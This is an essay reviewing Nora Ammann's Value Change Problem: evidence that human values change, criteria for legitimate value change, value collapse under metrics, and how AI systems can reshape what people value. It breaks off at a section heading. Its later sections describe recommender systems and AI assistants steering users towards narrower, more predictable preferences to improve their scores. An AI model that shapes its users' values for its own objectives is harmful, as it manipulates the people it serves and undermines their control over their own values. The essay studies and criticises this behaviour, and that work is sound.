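# How Human Values Form and Change, and What It Implies for Aligning AI

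## How human values form, and whether they really change

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want and value. People's values form and change throughout life, and AI systems are now among the things that can change them. The Value Change Problem is how to build AI systems that neither change people's values illegitimately nor obstruct legitimate change. Nora Ammann set it out in 2023 in a sequence of posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. She is a co-founder of PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), whose research fellowship brings people from evolutionary biology, neuroscience, the humanities and other fields into AI safety. Its organisers ask what can be learned from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI, and human beings are the obvious example of such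 a system acquiring values.

Ammann's argument has three premises, which also appear in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*. The premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. A change is legitimate if the process behind it is acceptable, whatever values result. She concludes that alignment must address both the danger that AI causes illegitimate change and the danger that it prevents legitimate change. The argument depends heavily on the first premise. If values never really changed, an AI could misread them but not alter them, and its designers would need to measure them only once.

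A value is something a person cares about that guides their judgments and choices across many situations. Psychologists use the word similarly. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) describes values as broad goals that serve as guiding principles in a life. A preference is a ranking of one option over another, and it may express a value, a passing want or a belief about means. Suppose a woman who values her health prefers swimming to running because she believes running would ruin her knees, so she buys a pool pass. If a doctor persuades her that running is harmless, she may come to prefer running and let the pass lapse, but her values will not have changed. Much of the dispute over the first premise is about how many apparent changes in values are really changes in preference like hers.

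### Where values come from

Some of what people care about is close to inborn. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, contrasts the wish not to go hungry with a taste for particular foods, which people acquire. In Shalom Schwartz's theory, the one psychologists use most, ten broad kinds of value, such as security, achievement and benevolence, serve needs that everyone has. People rank these values differently.

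Reward helps turn general needs into particular attachments. Alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner based a theory of values, called shard theory, on this mechanism. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher, illustrates it with a friend's smile. The smile activates the person's reward circuitry. The brain then credits the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or telling a joke, and strengthens thoughts of that sort. Enough of these events create a "shard", an influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and dormant in others. On this theory, a person's values are their shards, and different experiences would have produced different values. It is less clear how well the theory fits humans. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, found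 that its emphasis on context resembles what psychologists know about conditioning, but that it leaves out top-down influences on learning, which may make values less local than shards. Twin studies also complicate the theory because they attribute part of the variation in political attitudes to genes. Since no gene could encode an opinion about taxation, a shard theorist has to suppose that genes affect how the brain learns.

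According to research reviewed in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), children also copy the value priorities of people close to them in middle childhood, and family matters most at first. Adolescents then settle on their own priorities as they form an identity. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) traces how societies have deliberately shaped desire, from Aristotle, who thought moral education should work through habit, to modern schools that try to instil fairness and tolerance.

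The political scientist Ronald Inglehart looked instead to the economic conditions of a person's youth. *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006* (Inglehart, 2008) combines two hypotheses. The scarcity hypothesis is that people give priority to pressing needs they cannot take for granted, so those who lack physical and economic security put it first. The socialisation hypothesis is that basic values mostly reflect conditions before adulthood and change little afterwards. Surveys in six West European countries in 1970 found a large gap between the generations. Among people aged 65 and over, "materialists", who put economic and physical security first, outnumbered "post-materialists", who put autonomy and self-expression first, by more than twelve to one. Among those aged 18 to 25, post-materialists slightly outnumbered materialists.

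Later surveys, up to 2006, showed that the young did not become more materialist as they aged. Bad economic times pushed every birth cohort towards materialism for a while, but the cohorts then recovered. Inglehart's explanation for the generational trend is more doubtful than the trend itself. *Postmaterialism and the Economic Condition* (Duch and Taylor, 1993) found that economic security in youth had no significant effect on these values later in life, and that education accounted for the difference between young and old. Under either explanation, these values came from circumstances that could have been different.

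People's own choices can also change what they like. In an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that this could happen even if liking doesn't change, because ratings are imprecise and the choice may reveal which item the person slightly preferred from the start. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, pooled experiments designed to avoid this flaw and still found an effect of choosing. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which people still rated holiday destinations more highly three years after choosing them, but only if they had made the choice themselves rather than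 followed a computer's instruction. These experiments concern fairly minor preferences, and Kanwal and Tran note that the effect occurs mostly where the initial preference was weak or uncertain, so they are weak grounds for inferring that people's choices change their values in the same way.

### How much adults' values change

Inglehart's cohorts can't show whether individuals change, because people moving in opposite directions can leave the average unchanged. That requires surveying the same people repeatedly. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Respondents rated values such as freedom, family security and an exciting life. For each of nine values, the researchers then calculated a correlation showing how far people kept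 their rank relative to one another. A correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and 0 means the earlier order doesn't predict the later one. The correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 over the whole twelve years.

They also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61. It was lowest, at 0.48, in the youngest generation, whose members came to care more about security and benevolence and less about excitement and power. However, that group included only 106 people.

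A correlation of 0.44 can reflect careless answers as well as changed values. If values were perfectly fixed, slightly careless answers would still pull the correlation below 1, but by about the same amount after one year as after twelve. The drop from 0.53 to 0.44 is therefore the better sign of lasting change, and it is modest. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier studies with correlations of 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Few people can have overhauled their values in six weeks, so a good part of the initial shortfall is presumably measurement error. The questionnaire also matters. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues) used a different one with 270 people in their twenties and found correlations of 0.69 over four years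 and 0.77 over the next four. Their values were more stable than those of the Dutch panel, although one would expect less stability at that age.

The 1,599 people who stayed in the panel for twelve years were about a quarter of those who had answered in 2008, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu worried that people with strong social values might be more likely to stay. They reanalysed the panel with 10,860 respondents aged 25 to 70, most of whom had answered only a few times, and still found that individuals' values changed, more so among younger people. Smallenbroek and colleagues used two German panels, one covering 18 years and the other 26, and found that all the broad groups of values they measured kept changing until about age 40. This is evidence against Inglehart's view that values are largely settled by adulthood. Adults' values do seem to change, but slowly and mostly in the first half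 of adult life.

### The argument for malleability

Survey scores cannot show what kind of change has taken place. Ammann distinguishes three kinds: replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value displaces an old one on the same issue. Anna, for example, used to eat meat, but came to believe that animals matter morally and became a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value without losing any, as when Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion as well. In refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and later came to think that it also ruled out misleading people with true statements.

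Ammann counts any of these as genuine only if it could have gone differently. Clara might have refined honesty in another direction, for instance by deciding that white lies are acceptable or that honesty from duty is worth less than honesty from character. If only one outcome had been possible, one could say that a fixed but latent value had unfolded, as a bulb becomes a tulip. Ammann thinks children's development doesn't fit that description. A child who hates all violence may become a pacifist, or an adult who wants a strong state with a monopoly of force because that keeps the violence down. Nobody can tell in advance which it will be, so claiming that the outcome was in the child all along doesn't help predict it.

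Ammann admits that "could have gone differently" hides some difficulties. The natural reading is that the same person, with other ordinary experiences, would have ended up with other values. On that reading, the test excludes the unfolding of a fixed plan but not a mere change of belief, which could also have gone differently. Anna, for example, may always have objected to harming any creature that can suffer, and only now have become convinced that pigs can.

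The argument Ammann would give if she could give only one is the argument from open-endedness. It runs as follows.

1. Human beings have limited minds, and do not come into the world with a complete representation of what it might contain.
2. They therefore meet situations that they have never considered.
3. Towards a situation that is new in this sense, a person has not yet formed any evaluative stance.
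4. People nevertheless come to take a stance on such situations, and have to if they are to function.
5. Since the stance was not there before, taking it involves a change of values.

She mentions reliable contraception, which changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women, and artificial wombs, which may similarly change attitudes to parenthood.

The weak point is the inference from a missing stance to a missing value. Values are usually general, so someone who cares about honesty needs no new value to condemn faked videos when she first learns they exist. Ammann anticipates part of this objection. She says that anyone who denies value change must suppose that a person already held every later value latently, and so already had some representation of everything those values would concern, which no limited mind could have. But a general value works more like a rule than a store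 of stances, and rules cover cases that nobody had in mind when adopting them.

Her argument is stronger when a person's existing values either don't settle a question or point to conflicting answers. Someone who cares about both bodily freedom and the bond between a mother and the child she carries could learn every fact about artificial wombs and still not know what to think of them. In making up their mind, they would decide how far each value extends, and they could have decided differently. Under Ammann's definitions, this is refinement. Open-endedness therefore makes it very likely that values sometimes change, which is all the premise requires, but it doesn't prove that people can only reach a view on something new by changing their values.

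Ammann also draws on two works of philosophy whose cases are harder to explain by new facts. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that permanently and fundamentally change a person, including their values, in ways they can hardly foresee. Examples include becoming a parent, having a near-death experience, and being immersed in a wholly unfamiliar culture. Psychological research gives this some support. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies that found changes in people's values after migration and while raising children. Still, a sceptic could say that the new parent has discovered a fact she couldn't have learned any other way, namely how much joy a child would give her.

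Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is harder to treat that way, because her aspirants set out to acquire a value before they have it. Someone may want to appreciate haute cuisine while most of it still leaves him cold. He keeps ordering the strange dishes because he has some idea that there is something in them worth enjoying. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, because they rest on a value the person cannot yet fully grasp. In a phrase Ammann quotes, the aspirant has an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp of some good". If Callard is right, people can reason their way towards a value they could not have derived from the ones they began with.

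### Do only the means change?

The main objection is that all these people keep their deepest values and only revise their view of how to serve them. Philosophers and alignment researchers call the deepest values, those a person holds for their own sake, terminal, and the rest instrumental. Ammann illustrates the objection with two examples. In the first, a man who loves chocolates believes that there are some in a yellow box, so he wants the box nearby. When he learns that the box is empty, he loses interest in it but still loves chocolates as much as before. In the second, Garry aspires to love poetry and succeeds, but he may have valued pleasure throughout and found a new source of it.

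One reader argued in a comment under the last post of the sequence that what Ammann calls value change is change in instrumental values, and that people should not want their terminal values to change at all. If someone wants her political opinions to be able to develop, then her terminal value in politics is a meta-value, a value about how her other values should change. There is evidence that people often behave like the man with the box. Kanwal and Tran report that psychologists who study goals find that people tend to keep a goal and change the actions by which they pursue it.

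Ammann first replies that the objection explains too much, because one can always posit a higher value that stayed fixed. The box is valued for the chocolates, the chocolates because they are tasty food, and tasty food for the pleasure it gives. No behaviour could count against a theory that can always add another layer. She also replies that values as abstract as "pleasure" or "utility" are of little use for prediction or deliberation. Nobody could predict from them whether Garry will take to jazz next. And his friend Harriet, who can say in detail what she finds marvellous in a poem, is far more likely to win him over than someone who recommends poetry as an effective way to get pleasure.

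The first reply works against a defender who names the fixed value only after the event. It has less force against one who names it beforehand, because that claim can be tested. If the man wants the yellow box only for the chocolates, he should switch to a red box when the chocolates are moved there. If Garry reads poems only for pleasure, he should give them up for any easier pastime that pleases him as much. Some people would, but those who wouldn't have come to value poetry in itself. The second reply is weaker, because an account of human motives can be true even if it is discouraging to live by.

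Neither reply fully answers the reader's comment, which is mostly about what people ought to want. But the commenter grants what the premise requires, that actual people are not coherent enough to have immutable terminal values and that their values drift. The proposed meta-values do not remove the difficulty either. A value about how one's other values should change is a standard for acceptable change, and an AI serving a person with such a value would need to know that standard.

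### Telling change from noise

A person's answers to a values questionnaire may change because their values have changed, or only because they were tired one of the times they took it. The pattern of the changes can help distinguish the two. Schwartz's theory arranges values by compatibility, so that power, for example, conflicts with concern for everyone's welfare. In four longitudinal studies reported in *The structure of intraindividual value change*, Bardi and colleagues found that when one value became more important to a person, compatible values also rose slightly and conflicting ones fell. Careless answers wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern.

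Real change is harder to separate from noise in moral judgments about particular cases. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a study from Duke and Carnegie Mellon universities, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they stood to gain, their dependants, their drinking and their record of violent crime. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

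One measure, response stability, is the share of times that a person gave their own most frequent answer to a repeated pair. Depending on the pair, people departed from that answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The other measure, model stability, concerns the way a person decides. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers, in effect estimating how much weight the person gave to each feature of the patients. They then had the models from two sessions predict 10,000 random pairs, and scored the agreement after allowing for chance:

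model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the two models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, which suggests some real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). The weights are also closer to values than single answers are, because someone can change their answer on one close case without changing a principle, such as how much a patient's drinking should count.

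The researchers next trained AI models to predict the answers. Networks trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. These differences are weak evidence of change, because random answers would also be hard to predict. There is stronger evidence in three of the four sessions tried, where networks trained on a single session became less accurate the further ahead they had to predict for the people unstable on both measures, though growing fatigue might also explain this decline.

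Even the people whose answers were steady came to rely on fewer features of the patients over the sessions. They may have been working out what they really thought mattered, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have been saving effort, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which explanation was right, and recommend that researchers also ask people for their reasons.

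## What makes a change of values legitimate

Ammann's second premise is that some changes of values are legitimate and others are not. She looks for the difference in how the change came about rather than in where people end up, because a change of values also changes the standard used to judge it. A man with no interest in children may think that parents give up too much. Five years later he has a daughter, and his old life seems rather empty to him. Whether he thinks he has changed for the better depends on which set of values he judges by, and neither is neutral.

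Ammann takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions. A legitimate change of values can be a change for the worse, just as a fair election can put a bad candidate in office. Somebody might reason his way to a cruel outlook, freely and over many years, and the change would pass Ammann's test. Anyone who wanted to stop him would need other grounds. One reader of the sequence suggested tolerating a wide range of values and ruling out the rest, as common sense does. Ammann answered that the bounds would be hard to set and that common sense has changed dramatically over the centuries.

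She allows that some changes may be neither legitimate nor illegitimate, and that legitimacy may come in degrees. Her argument about AI requires only a real difference between clearly legitimate and clearly illegitimate changes.

### Three people who come to love jazz

Daniel (also called David in Ammann's post) dozes through parts of a concert that a jazz-loving friend takes him to. But he suspects there is something in jazz he hasn't yet grasped, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, and eventually loves the music as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system, the kind of software that picks the next video on a platform, shows Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later, Finley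 is obsessed with it.

All three end up with the same harmless love of jazz, so any moral difference between them has to come from the process. Ammann proposes that it depends on how far the person determined the process, and how far they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel easily meets both criteria, because he began on his own initiative, for the sort of anticipatory reason that Callard calls proleptic, and could have given up in any week. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods were designed to exploit her psychology and took away her control over the later steps. Another reader objected that real cults lose nearly all their recruits. If so, Elsa's case is rare, but the comparison still works.

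Ammann places Finley somewhere in between. Finley didn't go looking for jazz, the platform chose the videos largely for commercial reasons, and such platforms can encourage compulsive viewing. But nobody drugged Finley, and Finley could have closed the app.

The platform might argue that it has to show people something. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people towards better choices, similarly argue that a cafeteria must put some food at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) responds that a man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The parallel with Finley is imperfect because the platform was not trying to change anyone's taste in music. Like a passenger who pushes his way to a better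 spot without caring who falls out, it pursued its own goal without regard for the effect on others.

### Hard cases

A reader of Ammann's post tested several alternative rules against progressively harder cases. If an iron rod through the skull changes someone's personality, the change is surely illegitimate, and perhaps so is any change caused by physically altering the brain. But antidepressants also physically alter the brain, and few people would call recovery from depression illegitimate. Perhaps that change is legitimate because the patient takes the drug voluntarily. But by that rule, it would also be legitimate if the drug unexpectedly caused schizophrenia in a patient who chose to take it.

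Ammann's criterion works for the ordinary patient, who decides to start the drug and can decide to stop. It may even favour the drug, since depression itself can leave a person unable to change course. The unlucky patient's case shows that the criterion should also include a requirement about knowledge, but not too strict a one, since on Paul's account new parents don't know what they are choosing either.

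In the same reader's last case, Gandhi can earn a million dollars by taking a pill that makes him 1 percent more like a mass murderer. After taking one, he is a little more willing to take the next. He chooses each pill freely and could stop after any of them, so on a literal reading every step is legitimate, but the pills remove his wish to stop. He could sign a contract beforehand that limits how many he can take, but it would bind a later Gandhi who rejects it, and the reader did not know whether that would be legitimate. The case is a good reason to read Ammann's second condition more strictly, so that being able to change course includes being able to recognise a reason to do so.

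Other changes seem acceptable even though nobody can halt them. A third reader compared them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it would be dangerous to stop halfway. The reader concluded that such a change could be illegitimate and still acceptable if the person wants it now and would also approve of it later, with more knowledge and longer thought. (Alignment researchers call this idealised judgment coherent extrapolated volition.) Ammann saw the appeal of this, but doubted that everyone has a single idealised self, and asked how anyone could find out in practice what it would approve of. She conceded that her criterion is limited in ambition. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless each person could back out of the process. She accepts this loss because she thinks giving up on legitimacy risks much worse.

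That is a reasonable policy towards people who hold such buttons, but it is less convincing for changes that people bring on themselves. Having a child is about as irreversible as anything in ordinary life, and a criterion that held this against parents would be too strict. A free and serious decision to begin can apparently make up for irreversibility, at least when nobody else engineered the decision.

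Children are a harder case still, because they choose neither their parents nor their first values. Ammann offers her account as a starting point and says she has yet to test it on parenting and education. The second half of her criterion helps more here than the first, since a six-year-old can't determine her own upbringing, but her parents can raise her so that she can question it at sixteen. Nguyen (2024), a philosopher at the University of Utah, similarly sees nothing wrong in *Value Capture* with getting the "seed" of one's values from family, culture or religion, provided that one goes on to adapt them. A friend taught him to hear what was good in jazz, and he suspects she would have been disappointed if ten years later he had loved it exactly as she did.

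### Who does the determining?

If upbringing and other early influences formed the self that now "determines" its values, self-determination may only pass those influences on. One commenter pointed out that powerful people have shaped values for their own ends throughout history. Leaders have stirred up jingoism, and the commenter suspected that employers have taught people to value professional success more than the money or the work justifies. Ammann agreed, replying that nobody escapes their local ideology and that people have to judge legitimacy from inside a history that has already shaped what they value and can know. She hopes at most for processes that sometimes push against the limits of that ideology.

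Endorsing a desire on reflection isn't enough to make it a person's own, though this is a popular view in philosophy. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) shows this with an example from Marilyn Friedman. A woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. That wish is a higher-order desire, and it seems to have been planted by her upbringing. If we ask whether she endorses the wish too, the same question arises about that endorsement.

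Colburn's own test concerns what explains a preference. He develops it from the work of Jon Elster. *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation. It troubles him because a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes. He contrasts it with character planning, in which people knowingly train themselves to want what they can have. Both processes adjust wants to circumstances, and Elster had trouble saying why only the first is bad.

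According to Colburn, the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that would no longer explain the preference if the fox knew it. The fox can't believe that the grapes are sour while knowing that his only ground for the belief is that they are out of reach. Someone who plans their own character doesn't need to hide the explanation from themselves. The test also applies to the jazz lovers. Daniel's own account of why he loves jazz will be part of anyone else's explanation, whereas an outsider would set aside Elsa's account of seeing the light. Finley could check for a covert explanation by learning how the platform chose the videos. If Finley can still say what is good about the music, Finley now has reasons for the preference that don't depend on how it began.

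Colburn's test and Ammann's can give different answers. Colburn mentions a person who fails to reform himself and asks an expert in covert techniques to do it for him. Colburn would still count this as character planning, because the decision is open even though the means are hidden. On Ammann's criterion, the client's inability to steer the change would count against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet people commonly call them manipulation. A cult that used only such methods could pass Colburn's test and fail Ammann's. The two tests can be used together, since Colburn claims only that freedom from covert influence is necessary for deciding for oneself. They don't fully solve the regress, because a thorough enough upbringing might lead the wife in Friedman's example to approve of her obedience even after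 learning where it came from. But no one has a self that nothing has influenced, and neither test requires one.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) combines these ideas, arguing that the more power a system has over what people come to prefer, the stronger the requirements should be for disclosure, reversibility, reflective endorsement and the chance to contest its influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead asks whether a person's value judgments are authentic to the values they have. It gives the example of someone who cares about a forest and is unconsciously pressured by an AI assistant into putting economic needs first. Authenticity alone wouldn't settle that case if the person's values were themselves changing, because any new value is at odds with some old one. The example is troubling because of the unconscious pressure, which is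 a feature of the process of change.

### Which should fit which?

Ammann also puts the problem in terms of "direction of fit", an idea that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Beliefs should fit the world. If a woman believes her street is quiet and then hears traffic all night, she should change her mind. Values instead give us reasons to make the world fit them. If she values quiet, the noise doesn't show that she is mistaken, and she has a reason to do something about the traffic.

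Once values can change, the second direction is no longer automatic. The woman might move the traffic, or she might come to like living on a busy street. If she comes to like it, she may be using the fox's trick, or she may have discovered something about city life that she had been too irritable to notice. She would end up content with whatever happened to her if she always let the world reshape her values, but never allowing this would rule out every kind of value change that Ammann describes, including the refinement of values she already has. So if preventing legitimate change is wrong, an AI that protected people's present values from all influence would also wrong them.

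### Is it wrong to prevent legitimate change?

Ammann gives several arguments that preventing a legitimate change of values can be a moral harm. This doesn't follow from legitimacy alone. For example, taking up the harp is legitimate, but a town wrongs nobody by not having a harp teacher.

The first argument comes from republican freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit understands as freedom from arbitrary power. A society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change their values would violate this freedom. The argument has force against a government or company that could decide, without answering to anyone, what people get the chance to care about. It applies less to restrictions that come from accountable laws, or to an unintended narrowing of people's options.

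Ammann's second argument appeals to freedom as self-determination, which Charles Taylor describes as the extent to which one has shaped one's own life. The argument applies even when no one is exercising power. But Ammann has already defined legitimate change largely by self-determination, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion and gives no new reason to someone who doubts that self-determination matters much.

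She then argues that the freedom to revise one's values holds up when examined from several philosophical standpoints. Under Kant's categorical imperative, as she paraphrases it, people should act towards others as they would want everyone to be treated, so anyone who wants to protect their own chance to change should protect other people's. This argument only requires consistency, so it gives no reason for that protection to someone who would be happy for everyone's values, including their own, to stay exactly as they are. John Rawls's veil of ignorance provides stronger support. Rawls asks what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their position in it. People who don't know which values they will start with have good reason to keep a way out of them. They would also want protection from manipulation, so the argument supports balancing that risk against the risk of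 being locked into their starting values.

Only John Stuart Mill's argument appeals to people who care more about getting things right than about freedom. He argued that people have often been wrong about what is right or valuable, so they are probably wrong about some of it now and should preserve some freedom to change their minds. Mill was defending free speech, but later commentators have extended the argument to plans of life.

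Ammann's reason for judging processes also points to a problem with Mill's argument. By present standards, any earlier values that differed from today's will look mistaken, even if values merely drifted at random. The record of past error therefore proves little unless we can show that some of the changes were corrections. Sometimes we can, as when people gave up a practice after learning that it didn't have its supposed benefits, or after hearing from those it harmed. With that addition, Mill's argument is the strongest of the set. It also explains why the process matters, since openness to change is useful only if the process gives people some chance of discovering their errors.

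### Value collapse

People can lose this openness even when no one forbids them to change. Ammann's account of how this happens draws on Nguyen, who distinguished two stages in a talk summarised in UBC Philosophy's *Colloquia 2020* (2020). In value capture, an environment offers people simplified versions of their values, often as numbers, and these come to dominate their reasoning. In value collapse, the narrower values then cut people off from experiences that might have helped their values develop.

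Ammann illustrates this with the grade point average (GPA), the single number that sums up a student's marks.

1. A student starts with a rich but vague idea of a good education, and her school gives her an explicit measure of it.
2. What people value guides what they notice. She now attends closely to whatever raises her GPA, and less to wisdom, curiosity or civic duty, which it hardly captures.
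3. Since she seldom attends to those things, she seldom notices that she is missing them. Ammann says that her "error metabolism", a term from the philosopher William Wimsatt for the ability to notice and learn from mistakes, has weakened.
4. With little to challenge it, the GPA sticks. It comes to dominate her decisions, and the values it left out may wither.

There is decent evidence for the early steps. Nguyen relies on a study of the *US News & World Report* law school rankings, conducted by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the rankings, applicants often visited schools, read about their different missions and thought about what they wanted from a legal career. Espeland and Sauder looked at online discussions after the rankings appeared and found that rank dominated most applicants' choices, and that a majority seemed to care about it for its own sake. People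 who discuss law schools online may be unusually keen on rankings, but most schools also gave up their distinctive missions to compete for rank.

The third step is less secure, because a metric doesn't control everything a person feels. Nguyen himself took up rock climbing and at first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty. This made him miserable, so he began to look for elegant climbs instead, and flourished. He could tell from his unhappiness that something was wrong, which he couldn't have learned from the scale. Ammann claims only that explicit measures tend to narrow attention in practice, and cases like this suggest that the tendency is weaker when the narrowing makes people unhappy than when it feels fine.

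Value capture is also an awkward case for Ammann's criterion. Nguyen describes a couple on a European holiday who skipped the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbit counts. They had presumably bought the devices freely and could have taken them off at any time. Nguyen once tried to explain the harm of value capture as a violation of autonomy, but he dropped that version of the argument, partly because even people at their most autonomous get so much of what they value from others. He now argues that people who adopt a ready-made value miss the chance to tailor it to their own lives, and that this is a loss even when they consent. The stricter reading of Ammann's criterion needed for Gandhi's pills would also count some of these cases as illegitimate, since the couple may have stopped noticing any reason to take off their Fitbits.

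Ammann expects AI to intensify value collapse, first because it pursues explicit measures more effectively. She imagines a firm that uses AI to screen job applications. The system is better than a person at finding applicants who meet the firm's criteria, and better at ignoring everyone else. A human recruiter might come across an odd application and realise that the firm should have been looking for something different. If the system has already rejected that application, the firm never finds out, and the more of the process the firm automates, the fewer chances it has to revise its criteria. Ammann says this will happen unless designers counteract it. One simple remedy would be to have the system pass a few low-scoring applications to a human reader.

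AI could also extend the effect to more areas of life. In Ammann's example, George asks an AI assistant what hobby to take up. If it recommends only hobbies that suit his current values, he is less likely to come across something he would have learned to value.

She does not conclude that people should avoid explicit measures. Without grades it would be hard to compare a student's work in mathematics with her work in history, and people who share little background can still understand the same numbers. Nguyen similarly sees no harm in using a metric as a proxy if the person using it stays in control of it. A person can aim for a daily step count, ask after a few months whether they actually feel healthier, and drop the target if they don't. Ammann allows that some ways of making values explicit may improve people's ability to notice mistakes.

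Ammann takes seriously the possibility that AI could help people reason about their values and revise them. She quotes the philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra, who thinks that technology can easily improve morals, for example by enlarging the circle of those whose interests count. She doubts that it is easy, and for now she thinks AI systems are more likely to exploit the malleability of people's values.

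## How AI systems change what people value

Ammann's third premise is that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Deliberate manipulation is part of her worry, but the mechanism she describes requires only a system that influences people as it predicts what they want.

### Better predictions or more predictable people

Some predictions help cause what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on such predictions, gives the example of a bank whose model rates a loan applicant as likely to default. The bank charges a higher interest rate, and the extra cost pushes the applicant into default. Other predictions make their own outcome less likely. A hospital's model may flag a patient as likely to be readmitted, and the follow-up care she then gets keeps her from being readmitted. Perdomo and colleagues (2020)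 called both effects "performative prediction".

Machine learning normally assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D, whatever the model predicts. A model with parameters θ then has an expected loss, or risk, of

risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D

where ℓ measures how badly the model does on a data point z. Performative risk replaces D with D(θ), the distribution that arises once the model is in use:

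performative risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Since the model's parameters now affect the data as well as the predictions, training can reduce the loss either by predicting people's behaviour more accurately or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video platform could learn when a viewer wants chess videos and when he wants cooking videos, or it could show him so much chess that he stops looking for anything else.

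How far a firm can use the second method depends on its "performative power", which is how much a firm that runs an algorithmic system, such as a recommendation platform, can change the people who use it. Hardt and colleagues introduced this measure in 2022 to study competition in digital markets. A firm with little performative power can only learn from past data, but a firm with a lot of it can in effect choose which outcome to bring about and then predict that outcome.

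The measure tracks behaviour, which can change while values stay the same. A platform could get a million people to watch a video by moving it to the top of the page, without changing what any of them care about. Ammann concedes that some of the change is only in behaviour, but she expects a significant part to be change in values.

She also expects firms' AI systems to push people's values towards the simple and predictable, because firms profit from behaviour they can predict. She imagines an AI assistant that has to guess what its user would like to eat. It could guess more accurately by narrowing his tastes until he always asks for a burger and fries and no longer wonders about unfamiliar dishes. The assistant could do this without malice, and the user may be satisfied with every meal.

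A commenter who had worked on preference shifts in recommender systems disputed the link with predictability, arguing that an AI might do better by making someone's tastes less stable, as long as they shifted among things that all scored well. Most recommenders of the time also optimized only one step ahead, choosing whatever item the user was most likely to engage with at that moment. That item might be clickbait, which can make people harder to predict later.

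The commenter's more important point was that influence can be accidental or incentivised. It is accidental if it is a side effect of pursuing something else, as when television changed how people got their information. It is incentivised if changing people improves the system's score on its objective, which would give a system that can plan a reason to change them. On this view, a recommender that optimises only for the next click may well make viewing more uniform, but only by accident. One that plans for long-term engagement has an incentive to change its users, which the commenter thought was what most people feared.

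Ammann accepted the distinction and agreed that the pressure towards predictability comes from the economic setting as well as from prediction itself. But she replied that whether a system has an incentive to influence people depends on what one counts as part of the system. Suppose a company tests two recommenders that each consider only the next click, and keeps the one whose users visit more often a month later. Neither recommender has an incentive to change people, but the company has selected for any change in users that makes them return more often. Her reply is convincing for firms that work this way, and it means that correcting a recommender's objective might not be enough to prevent such changes. It doesn't show that the changes will make people's values simpler.

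Her evidence for that is weak. She cites three works for the claim that recommendation platforms make what people see and watch more uniform, but one of them, a 2007 book by Chechkin and colleagues, is a mathematics monograph. There, "homogenisation" means a technique for averaging the properties of finely structured materials, which has nothing to do with audiences. Experiments on chatbots test more directly whether AI changes people's values and makes them more alike.

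### Moral judgments after a short conversation

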